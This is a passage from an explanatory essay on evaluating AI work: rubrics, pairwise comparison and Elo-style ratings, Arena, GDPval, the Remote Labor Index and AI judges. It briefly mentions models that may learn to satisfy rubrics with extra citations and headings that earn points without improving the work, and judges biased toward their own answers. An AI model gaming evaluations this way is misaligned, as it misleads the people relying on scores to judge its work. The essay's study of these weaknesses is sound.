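This is one task with a handful of attempts, and the list was possible because people had already done the experiment. It is good evidence that pass/fail verdicts can hide progress, but weak evidence that models are making similar hidden progress on open research, where nobody yet knows what the requirements are. The list also measures only progress towards a correct result, so a model that meets all 14 requirements can't score any higher, however elegant its code.

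### Merit that nobody foresaw

A simple argument suggests that rubrics will have this problem with brilliant work in general:

1. A rubric lists merits that its author foresaw.
2. Brilliant work often has merits that nobody foresaw.
3. So a full score cannot separate brilliant work from good work.

Suppose two reports on the warehouse both score 16 out of 16. The first attributes the resignations to low pay and recommends a rise, with a careful estimate of the cost. The second points out that resignations jumped when the evening shift began to end ten minutes after the last bus, and recommends ending the shift 15 minutes earlier. Both give the resignation rates, use evidence from people who left and consider two causes. The company would much rather have the second report, but the rubric has no item that rewards spotting the problem with the bus.

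The argument also assumes that merely good work can get full marks, which is not always true. A rubric's author may be able to describe a brilliant result without foreseeing the method behind it. For example, "Proves this famous conjecture" would make a good one-item rubric, and several scientists in Into the Unknown set demanding numerical targets without saying how to reach them. The argument is much stronger for reports and plans, whose merit often comes from noticing something nobody had thought to ask about.

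A rubric can even lower the score of a good answer that its writers didn't foresee. In *Long-Form Tasks*, Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink describe how the UK's AI Security Institute grades models' instructions for laboratory work. Specialists have to list every workable approach in the rubric, because the AI judge will give a low score to a valid one that is missing.

Lee and colleagues provide some evidence of how much rubrics miss. They asked the scientists three questions about the agents' papers and divided the answers into separate points. They then checked whether the rubric covered each point and whether the AI judge agreed with it. Their percentages correspond to these counts:

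| Question to the scientists | Points they made | Covered by the rubric | Covered, and the judge agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the paper meet its goal? | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| What major weaknesses would a reviewer raise? | 133 | 125 | 104 |
| Is it near your original paper in quality or impact? | 73 | 55 | 35 |

The rubric and judge reproduced less than half of the scientists' views on quality and impact. One scientist complained that the papers "do not tell a story". Another objected that a paper summarised earlier work without showing how that work had motivated the new method. The rubric had two items on this, and the judge passed both because the paper did compare its method with earlier ones. The scientists' points are mostly about faults, and the papers they discussed had all failed. Merits are probably harder to foresee, since people who write rubrics have seen many more ordinary faults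 than brilliant ideas.

### Finding new items by comparing strong answers

One reply is that the rubric's author doesn't have to foresee everything. Zhang and colleagues start with items that an AI model, GPT-4.1, writes from the question alone. They use these items to score a pool of answers, then show GPT-4.1 the two best. GPT-4.1 looks for differences between the two and adds or rewrites items so that the two answers get different scores. The researchers then repeat the process with the new rubric.

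In one worked example, two answers to a medical question both identify a dangerous blood clot behind the eye, and each scores 18 out of 20 under the original rubric. The revised rubric gives points for calling for an urgent scan to confirm the diagnosis and for mentioning other nerves that the clot may affect. Only the first answer does either, and it now scores 25 out of 27, while the second scores 22.

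Zhang and colleagues focus on the accuracy of the highest scores because they use rubric scores to train models. In the form of training they analyse, an answer's probability is multiplied by a factor proportional to exp(score / β), where a smaller β lets the model move further from its original behaviour. If scores run from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1, the factor for an answer that scores 0.95 is about 90 times the factor for one that scores 0.5. Mistakes among the highest-scoring answers therefore harm training the most. In their calculations, scores that ranked only the top 10% of answers correctly could still give nearly the best possible result.

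They tested the rubrics on pairs of answers from a stronger and a weaker version of a small model, checking how often the answer that scored higher was also the one GPT-4.1 chose. They also used the rubrics to train the weaker version on medical questions, then measured how often GPT-4.1 chose its answers over the stronger version's.

| Source of the items | Stronger pairs ranked correctly | Weaker pairs ranked correctly | Wins after medical training |
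|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 40.3% | 66.2% | 21.7% |
| One pair of good answers | 42.2% | 67.9% | 22.4% |
| One pair of great answers | 45.8% | 66.7% | 26.5% |
| Four pairs of great answers | 49.2% | 68.9% | 31.4% |
| Four pairs of great answers from varied models | 47.9% | 69.8% | 34.4% |

Comparing great answers helped more than comparing good ones, mainly when the answers being judged were strong. Zhang and colleagues counted ties as wrong, so figures below 50% do not mean the rubrics did worse than guessing. Ties are to be expected when both answers satisfy a rubric. Even the best rubric failed to pick the preferred answer in about half of the stronger pairs.

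The experiment has two important limits. GPT-4.1 both wrote the items and judged which answers were better, so the refined rubrics may partly reflect its own preferences. The "stronger" answers came from a model with 8 billion parameters, far smaller than today's leading models.

The method weakens the argument about unforeseen merit, because the rubric's author only has to recognise a merit once it appears in an answer. If someone compares the two warehouse reports and sees why the bus timetable matters, the next version of the rubric can include it. But a judge who thinks the timetable is irrelevant won't add it.

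The new item would also be a poor way to compare models, because it would reward the model whose report inspired it and give no credit to a third report with an equally good but different idea. *Hybrid Open-Ended Tri-Evolution Makes Better Deep Researcher* (2026) goes further, telling its judge to leave out any item that applies equally to all the answers at hand. Testers who refine a rubric this way should use answers from models outside the comparison, or at least use the same number from each model they want to compare.

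### Leaving an item open

A rubric can also reward merits that its writer can't describe in advance if it includes a broad item such as "offers an insight that would change the company's plans". *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) combines strict checks, such as a word limit, with open-ended items scored out of 100. A score of about 60 means the work is useful but clearly limited. To give nearly full marks, the judge must find positive evidence that the answer is close to ideal, and not just an absence of obvious errors.

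This rule would help with the warehouse reports, because the first report could no longer get full marks for insight by avoiding mistakes. But the judge must again decide how good an idea is, which is the kind of judgement the rubric was supposed to break up. Open items are therefore likely to be noisier than the rest, and whether the bus idea gets 60 or 95 will depend heavily on the judge. If the item carries 5 points out of 21, that difference changes the total by only about eight percentage points, so it would be better to report the open item separately than to include it in the total.

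### Reports that pass every item and fail as a whole

Bad work can also get a full score. Suppose a third warehouse report gives all the right rates and sources, includes interviews with former staff, considers low pay and bad management as causes, and recommends a costed training course for new recruits. Each part passes, so it scores 16 out of 16. But the former staff clearly blamed the managers, and the report never explains why training recruits would help, so its recommendation doesn't follow from the evidence.

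*ExecRubrics* (2026) points out that such scores rest on the assumption that each item contributes to quality independently and in proportion to its weight. This is often false. In the replication exercise, a missing minus sign in some of the code made the lying player help its honest opponent, which would make the experiment useless even if almost everything else were right. Models that learn to satisfy rubrics may also exploit this assumption, for example by adding citations and headings that earn points without improving the work.

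Testers can handle some of these cases by turning certain items into gates, so that a report that fails one can't score well no matter how many others it passes. Pencharz and colleagues grade laboratory instructions on a ladder from 0 to 10, where each step requires everything below it and a score under 5 means something essential is missing. The drawback is that two answers missing the same component may both score 2, even if adding it would raise one to 3 and the other to 8. The institute therefore reports ordinary partial credit beside the ladder score. Gates also depend on strict marking. When specialists checked a sample of answers that the AI judge had scored 5 or above, they downgraded more than 70% of them.

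But gates are still items, so they only catch failures that the rubric's author foresaw. An overall verdict can catch others. Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, made the case for overall verdicts in university teaching, arguing that splitting a complex judgement into preset criteria can distort grades and that the theory behind the practice is weaker than most people suppose. In the holistic alternative, the assessor first judges the work as a whole and then explains the judgement.

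Testers can combine the two by asking the judge for an overall verdict before showing it the items, so that the items don't influence the verdict. The verdict will be noisy, but DEER's figures suggest that a single overall score can track specialists' opinions about as well as detailed items without guidance. A high item score with a low verdict may indicate a report like the one that recommends the training course, and a verdict well above those of other reports with full marks may indicate one like the report about the bus. Testers could then pay a specialist to read only those reports closely.

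## Comparing outputs side by side

A judge may struggle to say whether the report about the last bus deserves 60 or 95 for insight, but have no doubt that it is better than the report about pay. To give marks, the judge has to apply a consistent standard from one report to the next, which isn't necessary when choosing between two. For example, a judge who takes two points off every report's mark still puts the same report first.

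In comparative judgement, judges make many choices between pairs of outputs, and a statistical model turns the choices into a scale. This removes differences in harshness between judges, but a tired judge can still pick the wrong report. It is also hard to keep two forty-page reports in mind at once, so comparing long outputs may feel easier than scoring them without being more accurate.

### From choices to a scale

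The psychologist Louis Thurstone worked out the method in 1927. In one study, he gave 266 students pairs of crimes from a list of 19 and asked which crime in each pair was more serious. Thurstone assumed that the seriousness a person sees in a crime varies a little from moment to moment around a fixed average. If two crimes have very different averages, nearly everyone picks the same one, and the choices split more evenly as the averages get closer. The split therefore shows how far apart the crimes are in perceived seriousness, even though nobody has scored either one.

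In 1952, the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a model that is simpler to calculate with. Each item has a strength *s*, and the probability that A beats B is

*P* = *s*(A) / (*s*(A) + *s*(B))

AI leaderboards usually convert strength to a rating, 400 × log₁₀(*s*), as in chess. If A's rating is *d* points higher than B's, the formula becomes

*P* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A model rated 400 points above another has 10 to 1 odds of being chosen over it. A computer finds the ratings that best fit all the choices, so testers can rank two models that were never compared directly by using their results against shared opponents.

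The rating formula assumes that a single scale can describe everyone's choices. Suppose three equal groups of judges rank three models in the orders A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each two-thirds of the time. The formula gives all three models the same rating, which hides that the judges have different preferences.

### The price of a 20-point lead

Suppose model A is rated 20 points above model B. The formula gives 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.05)), so A wins about 52.9% of the time. For small leads, the number of untied votes that testers need for the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference is roughly

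votes = (1.4 / (*P* − 0.5))²

For a 20-point lead, this is about 2,400 votes. That many may be easy to collect on short answers, but long reports take time to read. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, a study from the Allen Institute for AI, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) had experts read and rank three research reports at a time, which took 45 to 50 minutes on average. At that speed, reading two reports takes about 32 minutes.

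| Lead in rating points | Stronger model wins | Untied votes needed | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51.4% | 9,500 | 5,100 hours |
| 20 | 52.9% | 2,400 | 1,300 hours |
| 50 | 57.1% | 380 | 200 hours |
| 100 | 64.0% | 100 | 53 hours |
| 200 | 76.0% | 30 | 16 hours |

One expert would need about 160 working days to detect the 20-point lead. If the expert spent a whole day checking each report, it would take 4,800 working days, or about 20 years.

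Votes are even less efficient at detecting rare brilliance. Suppose model B differs from model A only in having a brilliant idea on 2% of tasks. If judges always vote for B on those tasks and split evenly on the rest, B wins 51% of comparisons, a lead of about 7 Elo points. Detecting that lead takes about 19,600 votes, whereas counting outstanding reports took about 760 reports from each model. A vote records which report is better but not by how much, so a win for a brilliant idea counts the same as a win for a neater table. Letting judges answer "much better" would recover some of this information.

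### Comparing pupils' essays

Schools and exam boards have tried comparative judgement on essays and portfolios, which examiners find hard to mark consistently. *A meta-analysis on the reliability of comparative judgement* (Verhavert et al., 2019) combined the results of 49 such assessments. Reaching a reliability of 0.70 took 10 to 14 comparisons per piece of work, and reaching 0.90 took 26 to 37. Since each comparison involves two pieces, a hundred essays need 500 to 700 comparisons for a reliability of 0.70 and 1,300 to 1,850 for 0.90.

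These reliabilities are good partly because the judges did so much reading. Erosheva and colleagues found that one reviewer's score for an NIH grant application had a reliability of 0.34. If twelve such reviewers marked every application, their average score would have a reliability of about 0.86. A fair test of marks against comparisons therefore has to give the judges the same amount of time for each method. The calculation does not show that marks are better, because grant applications are not essays.

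Some assessments save time by choosing the pairs adaptively. After the first few rounds, the software pairs essays that have scored similarly so far, because comparing an excellent essay with a terrible one reveals little. Tom Bramley of Cambridge Assessment, an exam organisation, simulated this method in 2015 and found that it can inflate the usual reliability figure, which could be high even when the simulated judges chose at random.

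Suppose all the essays are equally good and the judges pick winners by tossing coins. An essay that wins its first rounds by luck then meets other lucky winners. If it beats one of them, the model counts this as a win over a strong essay and raises its score further. It seldom meets the early losers, and a loss to one of them could have brought its score back down. The scores spread out, and the reliability formula counts the spread as real differences in quality.

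A safer check is to split the judges into two groups, calculate a scale from each group's choices and see whether the two scales match. Testers who pair AI reports adaptively to save reading time should use this check, especially if each report appears in only a few comparisons.

### Arena

Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena, ranks AI models by visitors' votes. A visitor types a prompt, receives answers from two unnamed models and votes before the site reveals their names. *What Do Models Still Suck At?* (Gostev, 2026) reports that Arena has collected more than 5.5 million votes on text answers since 2023.

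The ratings have no fixed ceiling. A new model that beats the current leader 64% of the time will be rated about 100 points above it, however good the leader is. Visitors also bring their own tasks, so the prompts can become harder as the models improve.

But visitors may vote for an answer because it is long, well formatted or confident. Wen and colleagues found that training a small model on Arena votes made its wrong answers more convincing. In 2024, Arena's researchers introduced a correction for style, which adds terms to the Bradley-Terry model for differences in length and in the number of headings, lists and bold phrases. In simplified form, with length only,

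log-odds that A wins = strength of A − strength of B + *β* × (length A − length B) / (length A + length B)

where strength is now on a logarithmic scale. The computer estimates *β* from the votes along with the strengths. If longer answers win more often than the models' strengths would predict, *β* is positive, and models that write at length lose some of their rating. Length had a much larger effect than any of the formatting features.

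The correction is an improvement, but it can remove too much or too little. Some answers are longer because they include a useful warning or a second solution, and the correction may take away credit they deserve. It also leaves in place any advantage from a feature it doesn't account for, such as flattery.

A win also does not show that an answer is good, since it may only be less bad than the other. Mowshowitz chose between jokes on that basis when he voted in Karpathy's poll. Arena therefore lets visitors mark both answers as bad. In contests between the top 25 models, Gostev found that visitors did this in 17% to 20% of votes before reasoning models appeared, about 12% after the release of o1 and about 9% in the latest period. This drop may understate the real improvement, because people now ask harder questions and expect more. The "both bad" vote helps find tasks where every leading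 model fails, but it can't separate an acceptable answer from a brilliant one.

Arena also identifies expert-level prompts and groups them by occupation to compare models on specialist work. By early 2026, Gostev could select about 40,000 expert prompts from contests between top-25 models. On expert software prompts, the share of "both bad" votes fell from 23.5% in the second quarter of 2024 to 13% in the first quarter of 2026. The improvement was less clear in medicine, finance and law.

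Forty thousand contests among 25 models give each model only about 3,200 votes. If those votes are divided equally among five fields, each model gets 640 per field, too few to detect a 20-point lead. People who enter difficult prompts may also be unable to check the answers. For example, a patient can paste in a specialist's letter and vote for whichever explanation is easier to follow.

### Experts comparing research reports

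Hwang and colleagues hired five experts, four of them in computer science, to compare reports that six AI systems had written in answer to 200 research questions. For each question, two experts independently read and ranked the same three systems' reports, with ties allowed. The researchers split the rankings for each question into three pairs, which gave 600 comparisons.

Two experts gave the same verdict on 55.0% of the pairs. They chose opposite winners less often than the remaining 45.0% suggests, because it includes pairs that only one expert called a tie. Agreement was higher when the systems differed more, at 73.1% for the best system against the worst and 55.3% for the best two. Comparing the reports directly therefore did not remove the restriction of range that also affects panels choosing among strong grant applications.

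The experts also disagreed because they were looking for different things, and more careful reading would not settle that kind of disagreement. When they also scored separate qualities, one expert's rankings mainly tracked relevance and completeness, while another gave much more weight to whether the citations supported the claims.

The study's main purpose was to test ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark in which an AI judge scores reports for relevance, completeness and citations. Hwang and colleagues measured how well its scores matched the experts' preferences, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

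| | All comparisons | Only those where the experts agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking the six systems | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Ranking single reports | 0.25 | 0.36 |

The scores were better at ranking systems than at ranking single reports, because some errors average out over many questions. But six systems are very few for a correlation. Leaving out one of them, the research tool Elicit, raises the first figure from 0.40 to 0.70. The experts liked Elicit's reports much less than the AI judge did. The researchers had put all reports into one format to hide their origin, and they suspect this made Elicit's harder to read.

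Hwang and colleagues found that an AI judge agreed with experts less often when the experts knew the topic better. They had experts compare answers to questions close to their field, and then to questions the experts had written themselves about topics they knew intimately. The AI judge matched the experts' preferences in 65.0% of comparisons on the first kind of question and 57.3% on the second. The researchers conclude that the AI judge resembles a general researcher in the field more than a specialist.

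That is plausible, but there were only 60 comparisons of the first kind and 75 of the second, so the 7.7-point difference could easily be chance. A follow-up gives better support. Experts reviewed 151 passages where they and the AI judge had disagreed about relevance. They were significantly more likely to defer to the AI judge on questions merely close to their field, and more often called the disagreement a matter of opinion on their own questions. Someone choosing a model for specialists should therefore ask specialists, even though their verdicts may agree less with other people's.

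### GDPval

Some comparisons set a model's output against a human professional's work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in nine large sectors of the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work and supplied the finished documents, spreadsheets or designs. A task takes a professional about seven hours on average.

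For the published results, OpenAI used 220 of the tasks. Other professionals from the same occupation read the request and ranked the unlabelled deliverables. Each comparison took more than an hour on average, and graders seeing a task for the first time averaged 109 minutes. At that pace, 2,400 votes would take about 4,400 hours. The blinding was imperfect because the models had recognisable habits, and xAI's Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

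The best model in the first results, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons with the professionals. It did especially well on appearance, such as slide layout, while GPT-5 did better on accuracy. Appearance influenced the graders. When Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to check its formatting, and also gave it some technical help, its win rate rose by five percentage points. Formatting is part of the quality of a client presentation, but a buyer who mainly needs correct calculations would want to know how much of a model's score comes from appearance.

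A loss did not always mean bad work either. Other graders reviewed tasks that GPT-5 had lost and most often judged its work acceptable but weaker than the professional's. In about 29% of their ratings, they judged it unfit for use, including about 3% in which they judged it catastrophic. In another 23%, they thought GPT-5's version was better.

Scores have risen quickly since then. Fortune (2025) reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) gave these figures in April:

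| Model | Wins or ties against professionals |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 82.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% |

Four of these models are within five points of one another. With one verdict on each of 220 tasks, a score of 85% has a margin of error of about five points, so their order could be partly luck.

Disagreement between graders may also keep scores below 100%. In the first study, two graders agreed 71% of the time. If there were no ties and each grader had the same chance *a* of picking the better deliverable, they would agree with probability *a*² + (1 − *a*)², which makes *a* about 82%. With such graders, a model that was better than the professional on every task would win only about 82% of the time. Real scores can go higher, because ties count in the model's favour and graders make fewer mistakes when the difference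 is large. Still, a model scoring 85% may be closer to the practical ceiling than it looks.

### The Remote Labor Index

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, chose projects that were much harder for the models of the time. The 240 projects, most of them bought from freelancers, covered areas such as architecture, game development, video and data analysis. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. Three evaluators compared each of the AI agent's deliverables with the freelancer's and judged whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good, with the majority deciding.

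Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed rubrics for each project but dropped them because work could satisfy a rubric and still fall short of professional standards, particularly in design.

In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives a score of 41.3% for that model in November 2026, compared with 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.2 leads by nearly 50 projects, which is unlikely to be luck. The other two are about one project apart.

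The evaluators spent an average of 11.4 minutes on each deliverable. That was enough in 2025, when many agents submitted corrupted files or eight seconds of video instead of eight minutes. It may be too little for work that looks professional but has one hidden fault. Mazeika and colleagues expect evaluators to agree less as the work becomes more complex, and suggest using more experienced evaluators and giving them more time.

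The reported 94.4% agreement between evaluators is weak evidence that they would accept the same work. If two evaluators each accepted 2.5% of the work at random, they would agree about 95% of the time, because both would reject nearly everything. At an acceptance rate of 41%, random verdicts would match only about 52% of the time, so measuring agreement again at that rate would be much more informative.

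### After models pass the professional

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both measure how often a model's work is at least as good as a professional's. This measure is easy to understand, and it shows whether the work is good, which an Arena win does not. But once a model's work is consistently at least as good as the professionals', its score can't rise any further. An evaluator for the Remote Labor Index can record that an agent's work is better than the freelancer's, but the success rate counts it the same as work that only matches the freelancer's.

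Suppose model C beats the professional on 95% of tasks and model D on 98%. Testers would need about 590 comparisons with the professional for each model, or nearly 1,200 in total, to detect that three-point gap reliably. C's odds against the professional are 19 to 1 and D's are 49 to 1. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, D should beat C with odds of 49 to 19, or about 72% of the time, and about 40 direct comparisons would be enough to show reliably that D is better.

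For this reason, Patwardhan and colleagues proposed replacing the professionals' work with the work of ever stronger models. OpenAI's published results have moved in this direction. Instead of wins and ties against professionals, *GPT‑5.6* (2026) lists ratings from GDPval-AA, a version of GDPval in which an AI judge compares the models' work. GPT-5.6 Sol is rated 1,748 and GPT-5.5 1,494, a gap that corresponds to Sol winning about 81% of direct comparisons.

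The Remote Labor Index also has evaluators compare two agents' work and decide which is closer to completing the project, or which is better if both have completed it. The human standard has a fixed rating of 1,000, which models can exceed. These comparisons were already useful when agents failed almost every project. In 2025, the best and worst agents differed by only about four completed projects. But Manus was rated 509 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 411, so evaluators would be expected to prefer Manus's work about 64% of the time.

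A human reference on the scale is useful because, without one, ratings show only how models compare with each other. But converting a rating into a success rate is approximate. Under the formula, Manus's rating of 509 implies that it should equal the human about 5.6% of the time, more than twice its actual success rate.

Direct comparison can also separate models with nearly equal rubric scores. On AA-Briefcase, a test of office work for which Anthropic lists both kinds of score, Claude Opus 5.5 meets 61.2% of the rubric and Gemini 4 Carbon meets 61.8%. Yet in direct comparisons, Opus 5.5 is rated 189 points higher than Gemini 4 Carbon and slightly higher than Fable 5.2, which meets 66.1% of the rubric. Opus 5.5's work may have merits that the rubric doesn't cover, or it may only look better.

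Telling which of two outputs is better requires close reading, and even people find it hard when both models are strong. When evaluators for the Remote Labor Index compared two agents' work, choosing either a winner or a tie, they agreed only 56.9% of the time. In most disagreements, one evaluator chose a winner and the other chose a tie. They rarely chose opposite winners. The scale can keep rising after models surpass the human professional, but only while judges can still tell which work is better.

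## AI models as judges

Experts can need thousands of hours to work out which of two closely matched models is better. An AI model can read two long reports in seconds, so developers and the people who run leaderboards increasingly leave the judging to AI.

### How an AI judge works

The tester gives the judge model a prompt containing the task, the output and instructions for marking it. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) describes the two most common methods. The judge either compares two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie, or it scores a single answer, usually against a rubric. Comparing pairs is better for detecting small differences, but ten models make 45 possible pairs and a hundred make 4,950. Scoring single answers takes fewer judgments, but the scores tend to shift when testers replace the judge with a newer model.

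The tester then has people mark a sample of the same outputs and checks how often the judge agrees with them. Such checks have shown that AI judges tend to be biased towards long answers, answers with lists, answers in a particular position and answers they wrote themselves. The tester can correct for position by swapping the two answers and asking again. Length is harder to correct for. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), a correction for length made an AI judge worse at finding the best summaries, because people did rate the longer summaries in that collection higher.

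Some newer judges read the work and also run explicit checks on it before reaching a verdict. They might run the code they are marking or open a paper that a report cites. The survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) covers judges of this kind.

AI judges can save a lot of time and money. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 grade 47 school essays. This took ten seconds and cost about $0.19, while an administrative assistant took five hours and cost $300. GPT-4.1's marks were also slightly closer to those of expert graders, by about 3% of the scale. On answers to biology questions, the difference between GPT-4.1 and untrained graders was too small to distinguish from zero.

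Only three people, none of them experts, graded each set. The essays came from schoolchildren and the biology answers from a small, old model. The study is therefore good evidence that an AI judge can replace an untrained grader on ordinary work, but it provides little evidence about how well one would judge reports whose flaws only a specialist could spot.

Dev and colleagues also found that elaborate prompts usually didn't help. Putting the whole rubric into one prompt worked best overall. On a test of whether models comply with harmful requests, GPT-4.1's average error was 9.8% of the scale with this method, 23.5% when it scored weighted sub-criteria separately, and 43.6% when an AI model had first rewritten the rubric in more detail.

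### The tutoring pitch

Testers often use several AI judges and treat their agreement as a sign that the scores are sound. Song, Zheng and Xu (2026) tested this assumption in *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*. They collected answers to 100 writing tasks from 32 models and had Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 score each answer from 1 to 10. They repeated the scoring at 11 settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, for a total of 105,600 evaluations.

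The three judges ranked the 32 models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99. They agreed less on single outputs from the same model, where their scores had an average correlation of 0.72. Agreement was 0.67 on a measure that also falls when one judge scores more harshly than another.

The near-perfect agreement on rankings is less impressive than it looks. The models' average scores ran from 1.22 to 7.77, and eight of the 32 had received no training in following instructions, so any competent judge could separate the best from the worst. Choosing between leading models is more like ranking the models in second to fifth place, whose averages were within 0.21 points of one another.

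Agreement on single outputs also fell as quality rose. Across the 32 models, the correlation between a model's average score and the judges' agreement about its outputs was −0.513. The judges' agreement was 0.62 for DeepSeek-R1, the highest-scoring model, and 0.89 for one of the weaker models. The worst model was an exception, at 0.60, because its outputs were so incoherent that the judges disagreed about how severely to mark them down.

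Song and colleagues think the judges rely on surface features such as formatting, fluency and a confident tone, which are enough to identify bad writing but not to rank good writing. That is plausible, but restriction of range could produce the same pattern if a strong model's outputs are all fairly good.

The study also has no human marks. It defines quality as the judges' own average score, so a model that was good at impressing AI judges would count as high-quality. The best of the 32 models dates from May 2025, and today's leading models are much stronger. Judges could agree even less about the work of these newer models, but we can't estimate how much less from this study.

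One output, a pitch to investors for a Chinese tutoring company, forecast 300% annual growth in after-school tutoring and $50 million in yearly revenue by the third year. Gemini gave it 9.9 and praised its "masterful understanding of business formatting", and Claude gave it 9.3. Neither mentioned that China had banned this kind of business in 2021.

In a second round, Song and colleagues made each judge list relevant facts about the subject and biases that might affect its scores. The judge then wrote its own rubric and had to cite evidence from the text for each score. Claude now gave the pitch 6.5 and GPT-5.1 gave it 3.7, partly because of the ban. At least two of the judges could therefore produce the crucial fact when prompted about the subject. Gemini still gave the pitch 9.9 and wrote that the pitch turned the policy constraints into a competitive advantage.

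Across all the tasks, the judges agreed less in the second round about the outputs of the two strong models that Song and colleagues tested. Agreement fell from 0.64 to 0.43 for one model and from 0.67 to 0.53 for the other. Song and colleagues conclude that much of the original agreement was an illusion. But judges who write their own rubrics will agree less anyway, because they are marking different things. In a separate comparison, giving the judges only the same five headings raised their agreement from about 0.24 to about 0.62. So part of the fall probably came from the rubrics, and we can't tell how much came from the judges thinking harder.

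The knowledge step sometimes led the judges to agree for good reasons. All three found that a polished financial report on a games company contained invented overseas sales figures, and they scored it between 4.5 and 4.7. But the tutoring pitch shows that AI judges can share a blind spot, and adding a second or third judge with the same blind spot only creates false confidence.

### At most half the expert labels

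Testers can use expert labels to correct an AI judge's scores. The judge marks thousands of reports, and experts label a random few hundred of them as acceptable or flawed. Testers then measure the average difference between the judge's verdicts and the experts' on those few hundred, and subtract it from the judge's overall figure. This corrects the judge's bias, whatever its cause.

Without a correction, even an accurate judge can be misleading. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, showed that a judge that agrees with experts 85% of the time is guaranteed to rank two models correctly only if their accuracy differs by more than 30 percentage points. The ranking can come out backwards, as it did in the chess example with shared mistakes. On questions with two possible answers, this happens whenever all the models are right everywhere the judge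 is right. The models then differ only on questions the judge gets wrong, where it marks correct answers as wrong, so the best model gets the lowest score.

Dorner and colleagues then asked how many expert labels a corrected AI judge can save. They proved that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it is judging, the answer is at most half. The proof assumes the following:

1. Each output is either acceptable or not, and the experts' labels are correct.
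2. The tester chooses the outputs for the experts at random.
3. The method of correction gives the right answer on average, however biased the judge is.
4. The judge's verdicts are right at least half the time, but no more often than the model's outputs are acceptable.

The first step of the proof concerns correlation. Let *ρ* be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the experts' labels. With unlimited free verdicts from the judge, the best possible correction makes each expert label worth

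1 / (1 − *ρ*²)

labels without a judge. If *ρ*² is 0.5, each label does the work of two.

The second step is to show that *ρ*² cannot exceed 0.5 under the fourth assumption. A short way to see why is to count the judge's mistakes, which are of two kinds, missed flaws and false alarms. The judge makes at least as many mistakes as the model produces flawed outputs. So

missed flaws + false alarms ≥ missed flaws + caught flaws

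and there must be at least as many false alarms as caught flaws. At least half of the judge's warnings are therefore wrong. The best such judge catches every flaw and raises exactly one false alarm for each. If the model's share of flawed outputs is *f*, each expert label is then worth 2 × (1 − *f*) labels, which is always less than two.

Suppose 10% of a model's reports are flawed, and a tester wants to estimate that share to within about three percentage points. Without an AI judge, experts would have to label 400 reports. The next table shows how many they would have to label with various AI judges, and gives each judge's verdicts per thousand reports.

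| Judge's accuracy | Flaws caught, out of 100 | False alarms, out of 900 sound reports | Expert labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0 | 0 | 400 |
| 90% | 50 | 50 | 321 |
| 90% | 100 | 100 | 222 |
| 95% | 100 | 50 | 148 |
| 99% | 100 | 10 | 40 |

If 90% of the work is good, a judge that approves everything is right 90% of the time, but it never catches bad work. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a judge is useful when most of the work is good, and it becomes weaker as models improve.

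The last two judges are not subject to the limit because they are more accurate than the model. Dorner and colleagues say that the limit does not apply to tasks that are much easier to judge than to do, which are the tasks at the easy end of Wei's scale. They also extend the result to judges that make fewer mistakes than the model. A judge that makes half as many mistakes could save at most 75% of the labels, and one that makes a tenth as many could save at most 95%.

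On hard-to-check work, a judge could be more accurate than the model it is judging if it had something the model lacked, such as a set of tests, an expert's answer or the time to open every source. Without such an advantage, the judge has only the report and its own knowledge, which puts it in much the same position as the model that wrote the report.

The limit doesn't strictly apply when testers compare two closely matched models, because each wins about half the time and any useful judge is right more often than that. But the savings can still be small. If the judge agrees with experts in a share *a* of comparisons and its mistakes favour neither model, *ρ* is 2*a* − 1, so the judge has to agree with experts about 85% of the time to halve the number of labels. Hwang and colleagues found rates of 65.0% and 57.3% for their AI judge, which would save only about 9% and 2% of the labels.

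Dorner and colleagues' experiments gave similar results. On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge and a test of conversation, AI judges nearly always saved less than half the labels, and often far less. The main exception was a leading model judging a much weaker one. The experiments are two years old, but the theorem depends only on how the judge compares with the model it judges.

If the judge's bias were the same for every model, the ranking would be right even without the correction, but testers can't check this without expert labels.

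### AI judges against human graders

EuroExec allows a direct comparison between AI and expert grading, because two experts had already graded every answer. Arnal and colleagues gave the same rubric and checklists to DeepSeek V4-Pro, which was not one of the six models in the test.

| Model | Score out of 5, experts | Score out of 5, AI judge | Checklist met, experts | Checklist met, AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
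| Claude Fable 5 | 4.14 | 4.54 | 61.9% | 61.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.91 | 4.11 | 58.4% | 51.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.78 | 3.86 | 51.5% | 47.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.64 | 3.45 | 47.5% | 39.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.41 | 3.22 | 42.9% | 34.5% |
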